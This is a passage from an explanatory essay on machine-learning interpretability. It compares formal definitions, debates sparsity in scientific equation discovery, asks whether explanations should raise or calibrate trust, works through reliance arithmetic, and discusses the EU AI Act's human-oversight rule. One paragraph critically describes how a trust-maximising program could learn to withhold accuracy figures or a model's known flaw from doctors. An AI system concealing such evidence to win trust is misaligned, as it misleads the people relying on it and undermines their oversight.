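A method can also do better on a later tier than on an earlier one. A method for finding which ideas activate a brain region was rated "robust" at the fifth tier but only "partial" at the first, because the language model that writes up its hypotheses may oversimplify what the underlying model learned. A neuroscientist might not mind, since a hypothesis confirmed by brain scans is good wherever it came from. But the oversimplification should matter a great deal to a judge, who has to know what the model did with a particular defendant. Later discoveries about crime in general wouldn't provide that information.

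### Interpretability as translation

None of these criteria yields a formula that a computer could check. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, describe interpretation as translating what a model has learned into a language that people understand. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn a similar idea into an equation. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ (tau) a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

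τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left side, the model computes an answer and somebody translates it. On the right side, somebody translates the input and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable if both sides always give the same answer.

Suppose a model consists of only the first line of the re-arrest list. The computer stores x₁ = 1 for a man and x₂ = 1 for a person aged 18 to 20, and the model outputs 1 only when both are 1. For a man of 19, the model outputs 1, which translates as "re-arrest". By the other route, (1, 1) translates as "a man aged 18 to 20", and a judge who has read the rule also says "re-arrest". For the other three inputs, both routes give "no re-arrest", so the rule is fully interpretable to this judge.

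The result depends on h, which the definition leaves somewhat unclear. It could be what the user expects the model to predict, or what the user believes will happen. Suppose the judge understands the rule but thinks that young men with clean records are rarely arrested again. On the second reading, the two routes disagree, so the rule becomes less interpretable. This would confuse understanding a model with agreeing with it, as the physician with the seizure score did. The example in Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 paper is a model that decides whether a number is even, where the two readings coincide because everyone knows the right answer. The first reading makes better sense. It also fits an older idea that they mean their definition to cover: a method is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results.

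Barbiero and colleagues conclude from the equation that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, and that interpretability comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. They say that not every user will easily understand every interpretable function, but the equation has no term for effort. Somebody who spent 32 years working through a large network by hand would satisfy it, because they would reach the same answer as the network.

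Checking every case is also impractical. Two yes-or-no inputs give four cases, but a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a billion cases a second, a computer would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues therefore suggest describing each picture with a few concepts, such as "red" or "zero", that contain everything relevant to the answer. Ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 cases. However, checking these cases covers only the step from the concepts to the answer. A neural network may have turned the pixels into concepts, and a user can't follow that step.

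The two routes can agree even when the translation is wrong. Suppose somebody swaps the labels in the re-arrest rule, so that x₁ translates as "aged 18 to 20" and x₂ as "a man". A 19-year-old woman, stored as (0, 1), is then read as a man who is not aged 18 to 20. The judge predicts "no re-arrest", and so does the model. Their answers match in all four cases, because "A and B" is the same as "B and A". The judge would therefore pass any test that asked for the model's output, but would be wrong about whom the rule affects. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with Latin and English words for numbers, and conclude that developers need a separate step to match the model's concepts to the user's.

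### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026), which shares several authors with that paper, addresses the problems of effort and mislabelling. The user it describes has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to an object, and limited time. Let z be an object, such as a photograph, and g a change to it. Let c_w(z) be the model's score for how far the word w applies, and c_w^h(z) the user's score. A model f is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

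1. If c_w^h(g·z) > c_w^h(z), then c_w(g·z) > c_w(z). A change that makes something rounder in the user's judgement must also raise the model's score for "round".
2. If c(g·z) = c(z), then f(g·z) = f(z). Here c is the full list of the model's scores. A change that affects none of the concepts must not affect the prediction.
3. (g·f)(c) = f(c), for every g in a set chosen to suit the user. Here g changes the formula instead of the object, and the formulas that stay the same are the ones that the user can reason about.

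The third condition is easiest to see with straight lines. On a straight line, the value at any point is the average of the values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

The formula 3c + 1 satisfies this equation. At c = 2 it equals 7, the average of its values at 1 and 3, which are 4 and 10. The formula c² does not satisfy it, because it equals 4 at c = 2, while its values at 1 and 3 are 1 and 9, which average 5. If a user can reason only about straight lines, the equation distinguishes the formulas they can reason about from those they can't.

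The paper illustrates the conditions with a model that calls something an apple because it is small and round. First, the model and the user must agree about which objects are smaller or rounder than others. Second, changing the background of the photograph must not change the prediction, since the apple is still just as small and round. Third, the rule must be short enough to think about, so it can combine two properties but not a thousand. The first condition would also expose the mixed-up labels in the re-arrest rule. If a man of 25 were 19 instead, the score labelled "aged 18 to 20" should rise, but it would stay the same because it actually records his sex.

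Someone still has to choose the user, the vocabulary and the set of manageable formulas. The paper compares this to choosing the postulates of a geometry, where different choices produce different but internally consistent theories. Once the choices are made, whether a model meets the conditions can be calculated, and the paper concludes that this step needs no user study. It does recommend user studies for making the choices, which strongly affect which models qualify. The straight-line test, for example, sets no limit on the number of inputs, so a linear model with 10,000 of them would pass unless the developer also limited its size. Only experiments with people can show where that limit should be.

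The resulting definition is general, but only as a template that each domain must complete. Rudin and colleagues' formula has one placeholder for whatever constraint the domain needs. *The Standard Interpretable Model* specifies three kinds of constraint but leaves parts of them for the domain to fill in. It criticises Rudin and colleagues for making sparsity a central principle, but Rudin also holds that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others, so the two positions are closer than the criticism suggests.

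### Short equations in science

The disagreement over sparsity is sharper in the physical sciences. Researchers there use machine learning to discover equations from measurements, for example by starting with a long list of possible terms and keeping the few that fit the data best. Many researchers call the resulting equation interpretable because it is short. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, classified 16 papers in this area and found that all of them treated sparsity as part of interpretability. Only two also considered physical mechanism, meaning what the terms stand for in the world.

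Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is not enough. They imagine pressing on the free end of a beam and fitting an equation to how far it moves:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

Here u is the distance, F is the force, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers estimated from the data. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam growing stiffer as it deforms. They also see that the equation fails for large forces, because beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂) it predicts that pressing harder will move the beam less. If F is instead the hours a student spends revising and u is the student's exam result compared with the average, the equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the two terms represent, or whether the predicted fall in results is a mistake or a sign of exhaustion.

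In another of their thought experiments, a program discovers an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

The first term is the change over time. The next three represent the current carrying the substance, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term is as short as the others, but it corresponds to no process scientists would recognise. They argue against rejecting it as unphysical too readily, because a real discovery would also look unfamiliar at first.

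Rowan and Doostan contrast this with a formula for the energy stored in a stretched, rubber-like material. The formula is largely a logarithm of several exponentials multiplied together, and few people could guess its behaviour by looking at it, but any specialist knows what it represents. Rowan and Doostan call it interpretable, and say that a general neural network used in its place would be interpretable too.

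By their own definition, a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that can be derived this way. What counts as basic depends on the field. An engineer may take the laws of thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives them from the behaviour of particles. Nobody can derive the most basic principles, so by this definition they are not interpretable, and neither is a discovery that overturns them.

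Kepler's laws of planetary motion are their best case. The third law relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun:

T² = a³

Kepler's third law is T² = a³, where T is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun in Earth years and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's. A planet four times as far away as the Earth takes eight years, because 8² and 4³ are both 64. The calculation is easy, but Kepler didn't know why it worked. Rowan and Doostan conclude that his laws became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and his law of gravity. They do think sparsity helped, since someone is more likely to derive a short equation than a formula with thousands of weights.

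Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for almost the opposite property, one that depends on a model's form and not on knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², is equally interpretable whether G has its real value or is set to 1, because anyone can see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. They use "explainability" for the further step of connecting a model to what scientists already know. Astronomers, for example, use simple formulas to describe how dark matter thins out from the centre of a galaxy's halo. They know how each number in the formula changes the curve, but can't explain why the curve has that shape. Gambhir and colleagues call such formulas interpretable but not fully explainable, and the same would be true of Kepler's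 laws before Newton.

Part of this dispute is about words, since Rowan and Doostan's "interpretable" is roughly what Gambhir and colleagues call "explainable". But the two groups also disagree about whether people need to understand how a model works before they can relate it to physics. Gambhir and colleagues hold that people must understand at least some of how it works, so in their terms a model can't be explainable without being at least partly interpretable. Rowan and Doostan require only that scientists know what quantity the model represents, even if they can't follow how the model calculates it.

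It is more useful to keep the two properties apart:

| Model | Can a person follow the calculation? | Do scientists know what it represents or why it holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law in 1619 | Yes | No |
| Kepler's third law after Newton | Yes | Yes |
| A large neural network for the energy in stretched rubber | No | Yes |

Rowan and Doostan are right that a short equation can be mysterious, but their definition ranks the neural network as more interpretable than Kepler's law was in 1619. Anyone could have checked the law's predictions with pen and paper, and nobody could do that with the network. A scientist looking for causes may accept that ranking, but someone who has to check a prediction before acting on it should not.

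### One model, several verdicts

Nearly all of these criteria refer to an audience. Lipton describes a person with a reasonable amount of time, Murdoch and colleagues describe an audience with a problem to solve, and Rowan and Doostan describe a scientist trained in the field. Gambhir and colleagues say explicitly that the user decides what counts as interpretable. Each criterion also serves a purpose, such as checking a prediction, retraining a model or discovering a law. A single definition can cover every domain only if it leaves the audience and purpose open, and then it can't classify a model until somebody specifies them.

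Even for the same audience, different criteria can rank two models in opposite orders. The nine-leaf tree for the imaginary robots is easy to simulate, and everyone understands its questions about jackets and ties. ProtoPNet, the network that recognises birds by comparing them with stored examples, is far too large to work through by hand. But in *The Standard Interpretable Model*'s comparison of methods, decision trees, including optimal sparse ones like the nine-leaf tree, meet none of the three conditions. ProtoPNet meets the second and third by design, and developers can correct its concepts afterwards to meet the first.

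Decision trees get poor marks because the method uses whatever inputs it is given. It does not ensure that a column labelled "age" means what the user thinks it means, or that the inputs are concepts rather than, say, pixels. This objection is fair for a tree that works on photographs but weak when the column does contain people's ages. In that case, the poor marks reflect the method's lack of a guarantee more than a flaw in the particular tree.

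Gambhir and colleagues place large collections of decision trees towards the interpretable end of their scale, because the design of these models makes it possible to understand how each input affects the output. The prostate cancer model that Vallon and colleagues built from at least 100 trees would therefore count as fairly interpretable to these physicists, but it fails Lipton's test of simulatability.

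## Should interpretability raise trust or help people decide whether to trust?

None of these criteria measures whether people trust the model. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, consider this a serious omission. They define interpretability as how far developers can make a model understandable to its users, "with the goal of increasing users' trust" in the model and their willingness to use it. By that definition, a model that doctors understand perfectly but refuse to use is not fully interpretable.

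### The case for winning trust

Lahav and colleagues argue that "a comprehensible model is not useful unless it is also trusted", and they worry that good models will go unused. Doctors have a professional duty to justify what they do, so they are reluctant to act on a prediction they can't explain. The researchers trained a neural network on the records of 30,389 people with heart failure to predict who would die within a year. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.725, compared with 0.693 for the risk score clinicians already use. The improvement is small, but patients won't benefit from it if their doctors keep using the old score.

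Underreliance has done harm outside medicine too. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace research on the problem back to the 1980s. They report that operators' distrust of their control systems contributed to several accidents, including one involving a train in Baltimore, and that this led to training programmes meant to raise their trust. But in studies from the same period, people also followed computer advice that was clearly wrong, and raising everybody's trust would have made that problem worse.

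Lahav and colleagues built a program to find out what would persuade doctors to trust their network. It could show facts about the data, the network's design and its accuracy, simpler models that imitated it, and predictions for individual patients. The researchers had first asked three doctors about a longer list of evidence and dropped whatever seemed unlikely to raise trust. Fourteen doctors then used the program and rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5. The program treated each rating as a reward, favouring the sequences of evidence with the highest average ratings so far while still trying those that few doctors had seen. Thirty computer scientists looked at the same material and guessed how an average doctor would respond.

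Lahav and colleagues expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but four other sequences left them more confident. Doctors' confidence rose a good deal when they could change a patient's features and see how the risk score changed, and much less when they learned whether the patient had survived the year. The longest sequence of general facts about the network left doctors less confident than shorter ones did. With 14 doctors, these results are only suggestive, and Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants to reach statistical significance.

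They put the last result down to information overload. That may be right, but perhaps the doctors found something in the extra material that made them doubt the network. We can't tell from a confidence rating whether a doctor was confused or better informed. The weak effect of the survival results is also hard to interpret. Doctors should trust the network slightly more after learning that a prediction was right and slightly less after learning that it was wrong, so the average rating may hardly move even though each doctor has learned something useful.

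A program that learns only from ratings isn't rewarded for showing such information. If a poor accuracy figure lowered doctors' confidence, the program could learn to leave the figure out. It would also have hidden the most important fact about the pneumonia model, that it treated asthma as a good sign, because any doctor who saw that would have trusted the model less. Lahav and colleagues call this second dimension of interpretability "trustworthiness", but they measured how much users said they trusted the model, which can be high even when the model is bad.

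### A decision that can go either way

Rudin and colleagues reject the aim of raising trust. They hold that interpretable models only let people decide whether to trust them, so someone who understands a model may still distrust it. People have to make the same decision about a black box, but with much less information. Without knowing how a model makes its predictions, it is hard to tell whether it will keep working on cases unlike its training data.

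People may need to decide whether to trust a single prediction as well as a whole model. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, may need more than 130 inputs, and Rudin and colleagues warn that typing errors in the inputs to black-box models may have kept people in prison for years longer. Suppose a clerk types 11 prior offences instead of 1, and a judge using the four-line rule list sees that the third rule therefore predicts re-arrest. The judge can reject that prediction and keep using the list for everyone else.

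Someone might reply that the judge only needs to know how often the model is right. Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model demonstrably deserves trust, and interpretability "would serve no purpose". People might still feel more at ease with a model they understand, and Lipton allows that some may mean this by trust. But that feeling would be a poor reason to build a different model.

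A model's reported accuracy may be misleading. Rudin and colleagues describe a case from fertility treatment, where clinics use black-box models to help choose embryos. One model's reported performance was too high because the test included many obvious cases. In an invented example, any specialist would reject 600 of 1,000 embryos at a glance. A model that is right about all 600 and about 240 of the other 400 is right 84% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on the embryos for which the specialist wants help.

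An accurate model may still do something people object to. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police chiefs decide where to send officers. The chiefs may trust its forecasts without trusting it to account for racial bias in the records, or for the extra arrests that result when its forecasts lead to heavier policing of a neighbourhood.

Lipton's most useful point is that people deciding whether to hand over control to a model should care about which cases it gets right, as well as how many. Suppose that a person would be right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and two models would each be right in 800. The first model makes all of its 200 mistakes in cases that the person would also get wrong. The person could not have corrected any of them, so handing over control adds no mistakes. The second makes all of its 200 mistakes in cases that the person would get right, so a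 person who stepped in at the right moments could bring the total to 1,000. People can't tell from the models' accuracy alone which one needs a supervisor.

### Trust that follows the model's quality

People who are free to decide whether to trust a model can still decide badly. A doctor could study an interpretable model for an hour and then trust it because the software looks expensive. The doctor's trust would fail the standard that Jacovi and colleagues set.

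Jacovi and colleagues call the specific thing that a person trusts a model to do a contract. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, because a person who distrusts a model believes it may break the contract and refuses to take that risk. Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which cover matters such as privacy, reliability and discrimination. They want developers to state which contracts a model keeps, so that users don't assume one that nobody intended.

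Whether trust in a model is warranted depends on what causes it. A company with a large budget may produce both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often go together. Users who trust the model because of its interface will then usually get what they expect, but their trust is still unwarranted because they would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse.

Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust, the model's reasoning and its track record. They compare these to trusting a doctor for citing respectable studies or for having a long history of correct diagnoses.

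To trust a model because of its reasoning, a user has to understand how it actually reaches its predictions and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree may therefore give a layperson no such grounds for trust if the task needs expertise they lack, because they can follow every branch without knowing whether the questions are sensible. This source of trust also depends on the user's expectations being right. The imaginary physician who wanted age in her seizure score would distrust any score that left it out, even if age turned out not to matter.

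A track record can come from an expert who vouches for the model, from results in actual use, or from a set of test cases. A user who relies on a track record is trusting the evaluation, so the test has to resemble the cases the model will face. The embryo test did not meet this requirement. A developer can also design test cases for a particular contract, for example by comparing a model's performance on people of different races. People disagree about whether a good track record is enough without any understanding of how the model works.

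Jacovi and colleagues use these definitions to revise the common claim that explanations should increase trust. In their version, an explanation may make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model, or "increase the distrust of the user in a non-trustworthy AI". Each aim applies to a stated contract, and the resulting trust or distrust should be warranted. They value warranted distrust because few models will keep every contract that matters. People who know which contracts a model breaks can still use it for the others.

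An explanation can make a model more trustworthy without changing any of its predictions. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 50% of yes-or-no questions, no better than a coin toss, but whose mistakes follow a pattern. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model assesses 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and gets 450 right in the first group and 50 in the second. A loan officer who doesn't know about the pattern gains nothing from the model, but one who does can follow its predictions for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 900 times out of 1,000.

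Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance. This is a good account of what a user needs. The loan officer has to know when the model fails, and in this example a table of past results for each group would have shown that just as well as an explanation of how the model works.

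They also propose a test for whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, then change its real quality by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The more people's trust changes, the more of their original trust was warranted.

Lahav and colleagues could have tried this by secretly replacing their network with one that gave random risk scores, then letting the program search again for the most persuasive evidence. If the doctors had ended up just as confident, their original confidence would have depended little on the network. We can't predict the result from the published ratings, because they measure only how much the doctors trusted one network of fixed quality. Jacovi and colleagues stress that the level of trust alone can't show whether it is warranted.

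The test also has a weakness, because it measures trust in the model as a whole. Suppose a doctor's confidence drops from 4 to 2 when the predictions get worse. The doctor has correctly noticed that something is wrong, but may still not know which predictions to reject.

### Accepting more advice or accepting better advice

People can also judge a system more accurately without relying on it any differently. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 1994 experiment in which information about a system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The number of right decisions depends on reliance, so the effects of different kinds of reliance are worth working out.

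Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that each have many possible answers, such as which of several dozen conditions a patient has. It gets 800 right. A person who rejects its advice and answers alone is right 70% of the time.

If the person accepts 60% of the advice at random, they accept 480 right answers and 120 wrong ones. They answer the other 400 questions alone and get 280 right, for a total of 760. If something persuades them to accept 90% at random, they get 720 + 70 = 790 right. Accepting more advice produces 30 more right answers, which so far supports the case for winning trust.

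Now suppose the person learns something about the model that helps them recognise its mistakes, so they accept 90% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. That gives them 720 right answers from the model, as before. They reject 80 pieces of right advice and 140 pieces of wrong advice, and answer 70% of those 220 questions correctly, which adds 154. The total is 874, although they accept 780 pieces of advice instead of 900.

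The last two columns of this table show what happens if the person is less good at answering alone:

| How the person treats the advice | Advice accepted | Right answers if correct 70% of the time alone | If 50% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% at random | 600 | 760 | 680 | 600 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 900 | 790 | 770 | 750 |
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 780 | 874 | 830 | 786 |

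The selective person always beats the one who accepts 90% at random, because both get 720 right answers from the model and the selective one has more questions left to try alone. If p is the chance of being right alone, the selective person gets 720 + 220p right answers. Someone who accepts everything gets 800, so the selective person does better only when p is more than about 36%. Below that, they lose more by rejecting right advice than they gain by rejecting wrong advice, because they too rarely find the right answer themselves.

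The example assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that answering alone has no downside, although in a busy clinic it would take time. It also assumes that the person is equally good at the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. In practice, a case that is hard for the model may be hard for the person too. If the person were right on 77.5% of the questions the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, which still makes 70% overall, the selective total would fall from 874 to 838.

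The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting advice means giving the opposite answer, which is right exactly when the advice is wrong. The totals would then be 560 for accepting 60% at random, 740 for accepting 90% at random and 860 for the selective person.

The most important assumption is that the model, which gets 800 questions right, is better than the person, who gets 700 right alone. If the model got only 600 right, accepting 60% of its advice at random would give 640 right answers, and accepting 90% would give 610. A persuasive presentation that moved people from 60% to 90% would gain 30 right answers with the 800-point model and lose 30 with the 600-point one. Trying to win trust is therefore reasonable only after somebody has established that the model deserves it. Even then, increasing trust alone can raise the score to at most 800, the model's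 own score. To do better, the person has to be able to tell some of the good advice from the bad.

Raees and Papangelis say that people who accept every decision from an accurate system are merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. That is correct by their definition, since such people accept all 200 mistakes. But in this example, someone who can't tell which advice is wrong does best by accepting all of it, so telling them to be more sceptical would be bad advice.

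Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance lead to contradictions here. For example, the person who accepts 90% of the model's advice at random gets 790 right, which is worse than the model alone, so it seems they should rely on it more. But 180 of their 210 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, so it also seems they should rely on it less.

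Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two losses. One comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice. They measure both against an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. In a simpler comparison, someone who accepted 78% of the advice at random would get 778 answers right. The selective person also accepts 78% but gets 874 right, and all 96 extra right answers come from choosing which advice to accept.

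The two losses call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with a mistaken idea of how often the model is right may only need to see its accuracy on held-back cases. Those who know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases may need stronger incentives, a procedure that makes them think before accepting, or better information, such as an explanation. Interpretability therefore has a more specific purpose than raising trust. People can use an accuracy figure to judge how much to trust a model on average, but they need something more to decide when to trust it.

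It also means that an average acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether an explanation has worked. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a model that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow two thirds of its advice. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3%, if they reject only right advice, to 100%, if they reject only wrong advice and correct it every time.

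Even the acceptance rate is hard to interpret, because people often agree with a model without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. If the person and the model in the example made their mistakes independently, both would answer 560 of the 1,000 questions correctly before the person saw any advice. To measure reliance, researchers therefore need to record the person's own answer first and look at the cases where it differs from the model's.

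### The European rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice.

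As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rule until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

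Article 14 is closer to Rudin and colleagues' position than to Lahav and colleagues', because overseers must be free to decide against the system. But being aware of automation bias doesn't help anyone recognise a wrong prediction. In the example above, an overseer who responded to a warning by accepting a random 60% of the advice instead of 90% would get 30 fewer answers right. The duty to help overseers interpret the output could do more good, if what they learn differs between predictions they should accept and those they should reject.

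## Is it necessary to understand a model in order to trust it?

People who oversee a model could learn when to override it by studying how it works, or by keeping a record of when it is right and wrong. Rudin doesn't think a record is enough. She told Quanta Magazine in *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* that anyone who wants to trust a prediction needs to "understand how all the computations work".

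One of her examples comes from a project with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. Her team delivered a model that used the number of neutral cables, and people at the company said at once that this number shouldn't be in there. They were right, because the database had a flaw. A test on held-back records might well have missed the flaw, since those records would have come from the same database.

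Rudin and colleagues argue that black-box models often get the right answer for the wrong reason, so they do well in training and badly in practice. Someone who knows why a model makes its predictions has some basis for judging whether those reasons will hold elsewhere.

This is a good argument for knowing something about how a model works, but it doesn't show that people must understand every computation. Rudin's own networks for reading mammograms wouldn't meet that standard. In the same interview, she calls them highly complex but considers them interpretable because, like the bird-recognition network, they compare parts of each new image with training images. In practice, then, Rudin asks only that people can see what a prediction is based on.

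Some researchers think careful testing is enough to trust a model. Rudin recalls people yelling at her after talks that they didn't need interpretable models: "we just test it really carefully and it's fine".

### Shen's case for testing

Shen (2022) develops that reply in detail in *Trust in AI*, beginning with machines that people already trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first, then gradually stop as the device proves reliable.

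Shen treats a model as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. It has no motives to worry about, so trusting it is a matter of predicting what it will do. He borrows the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and makes it measurable. A contract specifies the kind of cases the model will face, the tasks on which to score it, and what counts as success. Trust is then a probability:

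P(the model meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

In an invented example, a hospital wants a model that is right 95% of the time. It thinks its model is equally likely to be that good or to be right only 80% of the time. The model then gets 19 of 20 test cases right. A model with 95% accuracy would do this about 38% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy about 6% of the time, so the probability that the hospital has the better model rises from 50% to 87%. Shen advises people to start pessimistic, because models often learn shortcuts that stop working outside the training data. If the hospital had started with a probability of 20%, the same test would have raised it only to 62%.

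Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. One certificate might pair a model's score on cases held back from training with the conclusion that it will do equally well on similar cases. He suggests scoring certificates from 1 to 5 on how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, how relevant it is to the contract and how well people can understand it. The conclusions drawn about early medical models often didn't follow from the evidence. Developers tested the models on patients from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another, although the evidence only supported a conclusion about the first hospital.

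Certificates can also come from a model's design. For example, the constraint on tumour stage in Vallon and colleagues' prostate cancer model holds for every possible patient, which no test could establish.

To compare this kind of evidence with interpretability, Shen sets out a ladder of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Someone who doesn't realise that a model chooses the advertisements they see |
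| 1 | See what goes in and what comes out, but run the model only to a limited extent | A researcher trying another team's model through a website that restricts its use |
| 2 | Run the model on anything, without seeing inside | Someone using Google Translate |
| 3 | Run the model and understand how it works | A researcher who has built an interpretable model |

His main argument is that trust does not require level 3, which adds interpretability. Trust depends on how likely the model is to meet its contract, and a person at level 2 can already collect the evidence needed to estimate that probability by running the model on any data and any task.

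He then argues that understanding alone is usually not enough. Programmers may trust a few lines of code after reading them, but they test longer programs however carefully they have read them. Nobody can work out what some programs will do except by running them. Regulators likewise want trials of a new drug, not just a theory of why it should work.

The paper's full title says that running a black box is "necessary and sufficient" for trust, but Shen argues for a weaker claim than "necessary". He accepts that knowing how a model works inside can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, and says only that people need to run the model "on many real problems". The distinction between knowing the model and running it hardly matters for the four-line re-arrest list, because anyone who can read the list can run it in their head.

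The claim that level 2 is sufficient is the more serious problem. Running a model doesn't show whether its predictions are right. Someone with unlimited access to a re-arrest model could enter a million imaginary defendants and learn nothing about its accuracy, because there would be no real outcomes to compare with the predictions. They need real cases with known outcomes, of the kind the contract covers. Shen says that level 2 is enough "in principle" and that getting the evidence can take enormous effort, but sometimes the evidence doesn't exist.

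His two examples avoid this difficulty. A patient with a pacemaker can check whether it is working by feeling for a pulse, as often as they like. ECG machines are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because the engineers who design them know how they work. They show that a doctor doesn't have to understand a machine personally, but not that nobody has to. The same is true of magnetic resonance imaging, which, according to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), opponents of mandatory explanations often cite.

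Many doctors seem content to leave understanding a model to others. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation of electrocardiograms* (2025) found that most clinicians interviewed about AI that reads ECGs did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, provided that high accuracy was guaranteed. One said they would rather know less because they were already overwhelmed. But accuracy is hard to guarantee, because someone has to find out whether it will last.

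### What Shen grants to interpretability

Shen does see advantages in understanding a model, one of which is that it can reduce the need for data. A computer can run a model much faster than a person can, but he argues that a model a person can work through by hand is still useful, because someone who understands it can think up realistic cases where it would go wrong without having to collect them.

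Understanding a model also helps when people can't yet say exactly what they want from it. Someone may look at how a model works, feel that it is unfair, and only later identify which definition of fairness it violates. Shen has reservations about this, because he thinks developers should define the contract first and then build a model to meet it. But his own example shows that they can't always do so, because people may not know that the contract had to rule out an unfair model until they have seen one.

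He thinks understanding a model is most useful for finding its faults. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by detecting spoons, because spoons often appeared in the training pictures of sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will miss sauce without a spoon and report sauce when there is only a spoon. The power company's objection to the neutral cables was the same kind of evidence, and it required no test.

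Understanding how a model works can give people much stronger reasons to reject it than to trust it. Shen points out that dozens of findings that a model has learned "the right things" would not establish that it will perform well. But a single finding that it has learned the wrong thing can be enough to reject it for some purpose. This fits Rudin and colleagues' view that interpretability may lead people to distrust a model. Shen adds that a black box deserves more trust than a transparent model if it clearly meets a contract better.

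### When a good score misleads

The fertility model's developers tested it on many obvious cases, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reported scores. The score was an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 embryos would lead to a pregnancy and 800 would not, and that any specialist would reject 600 of those 800 at a glance. The model always ranks the 600 obvious failures below the successes. Against the other 200 failures, it gets the order right only 60% of the time. Its AUC is

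(600 × 1 + 200 × 0.6) / 800 = 0.90.

A clinic would probably be impressed by 0.90, but on the embryos where the specialist needs help the figure is 0.60.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that if people can't trust a model's reported performance, interpretability becomes a crucial remaining way to assess it. Shen could reasonably reply that the clinic should run a better test, one that leaves out the obvious embryos. That would expose the weakness without anyone looking inside the model. But the clinic needs level 2 access and its own records to run this test, and a buyer who has seen only the seller's figure has neither. Rudin and colleagues also report that because clinics can't easily detect the model's errors as they happen, they may have to match the conditions in which the developers trained it.

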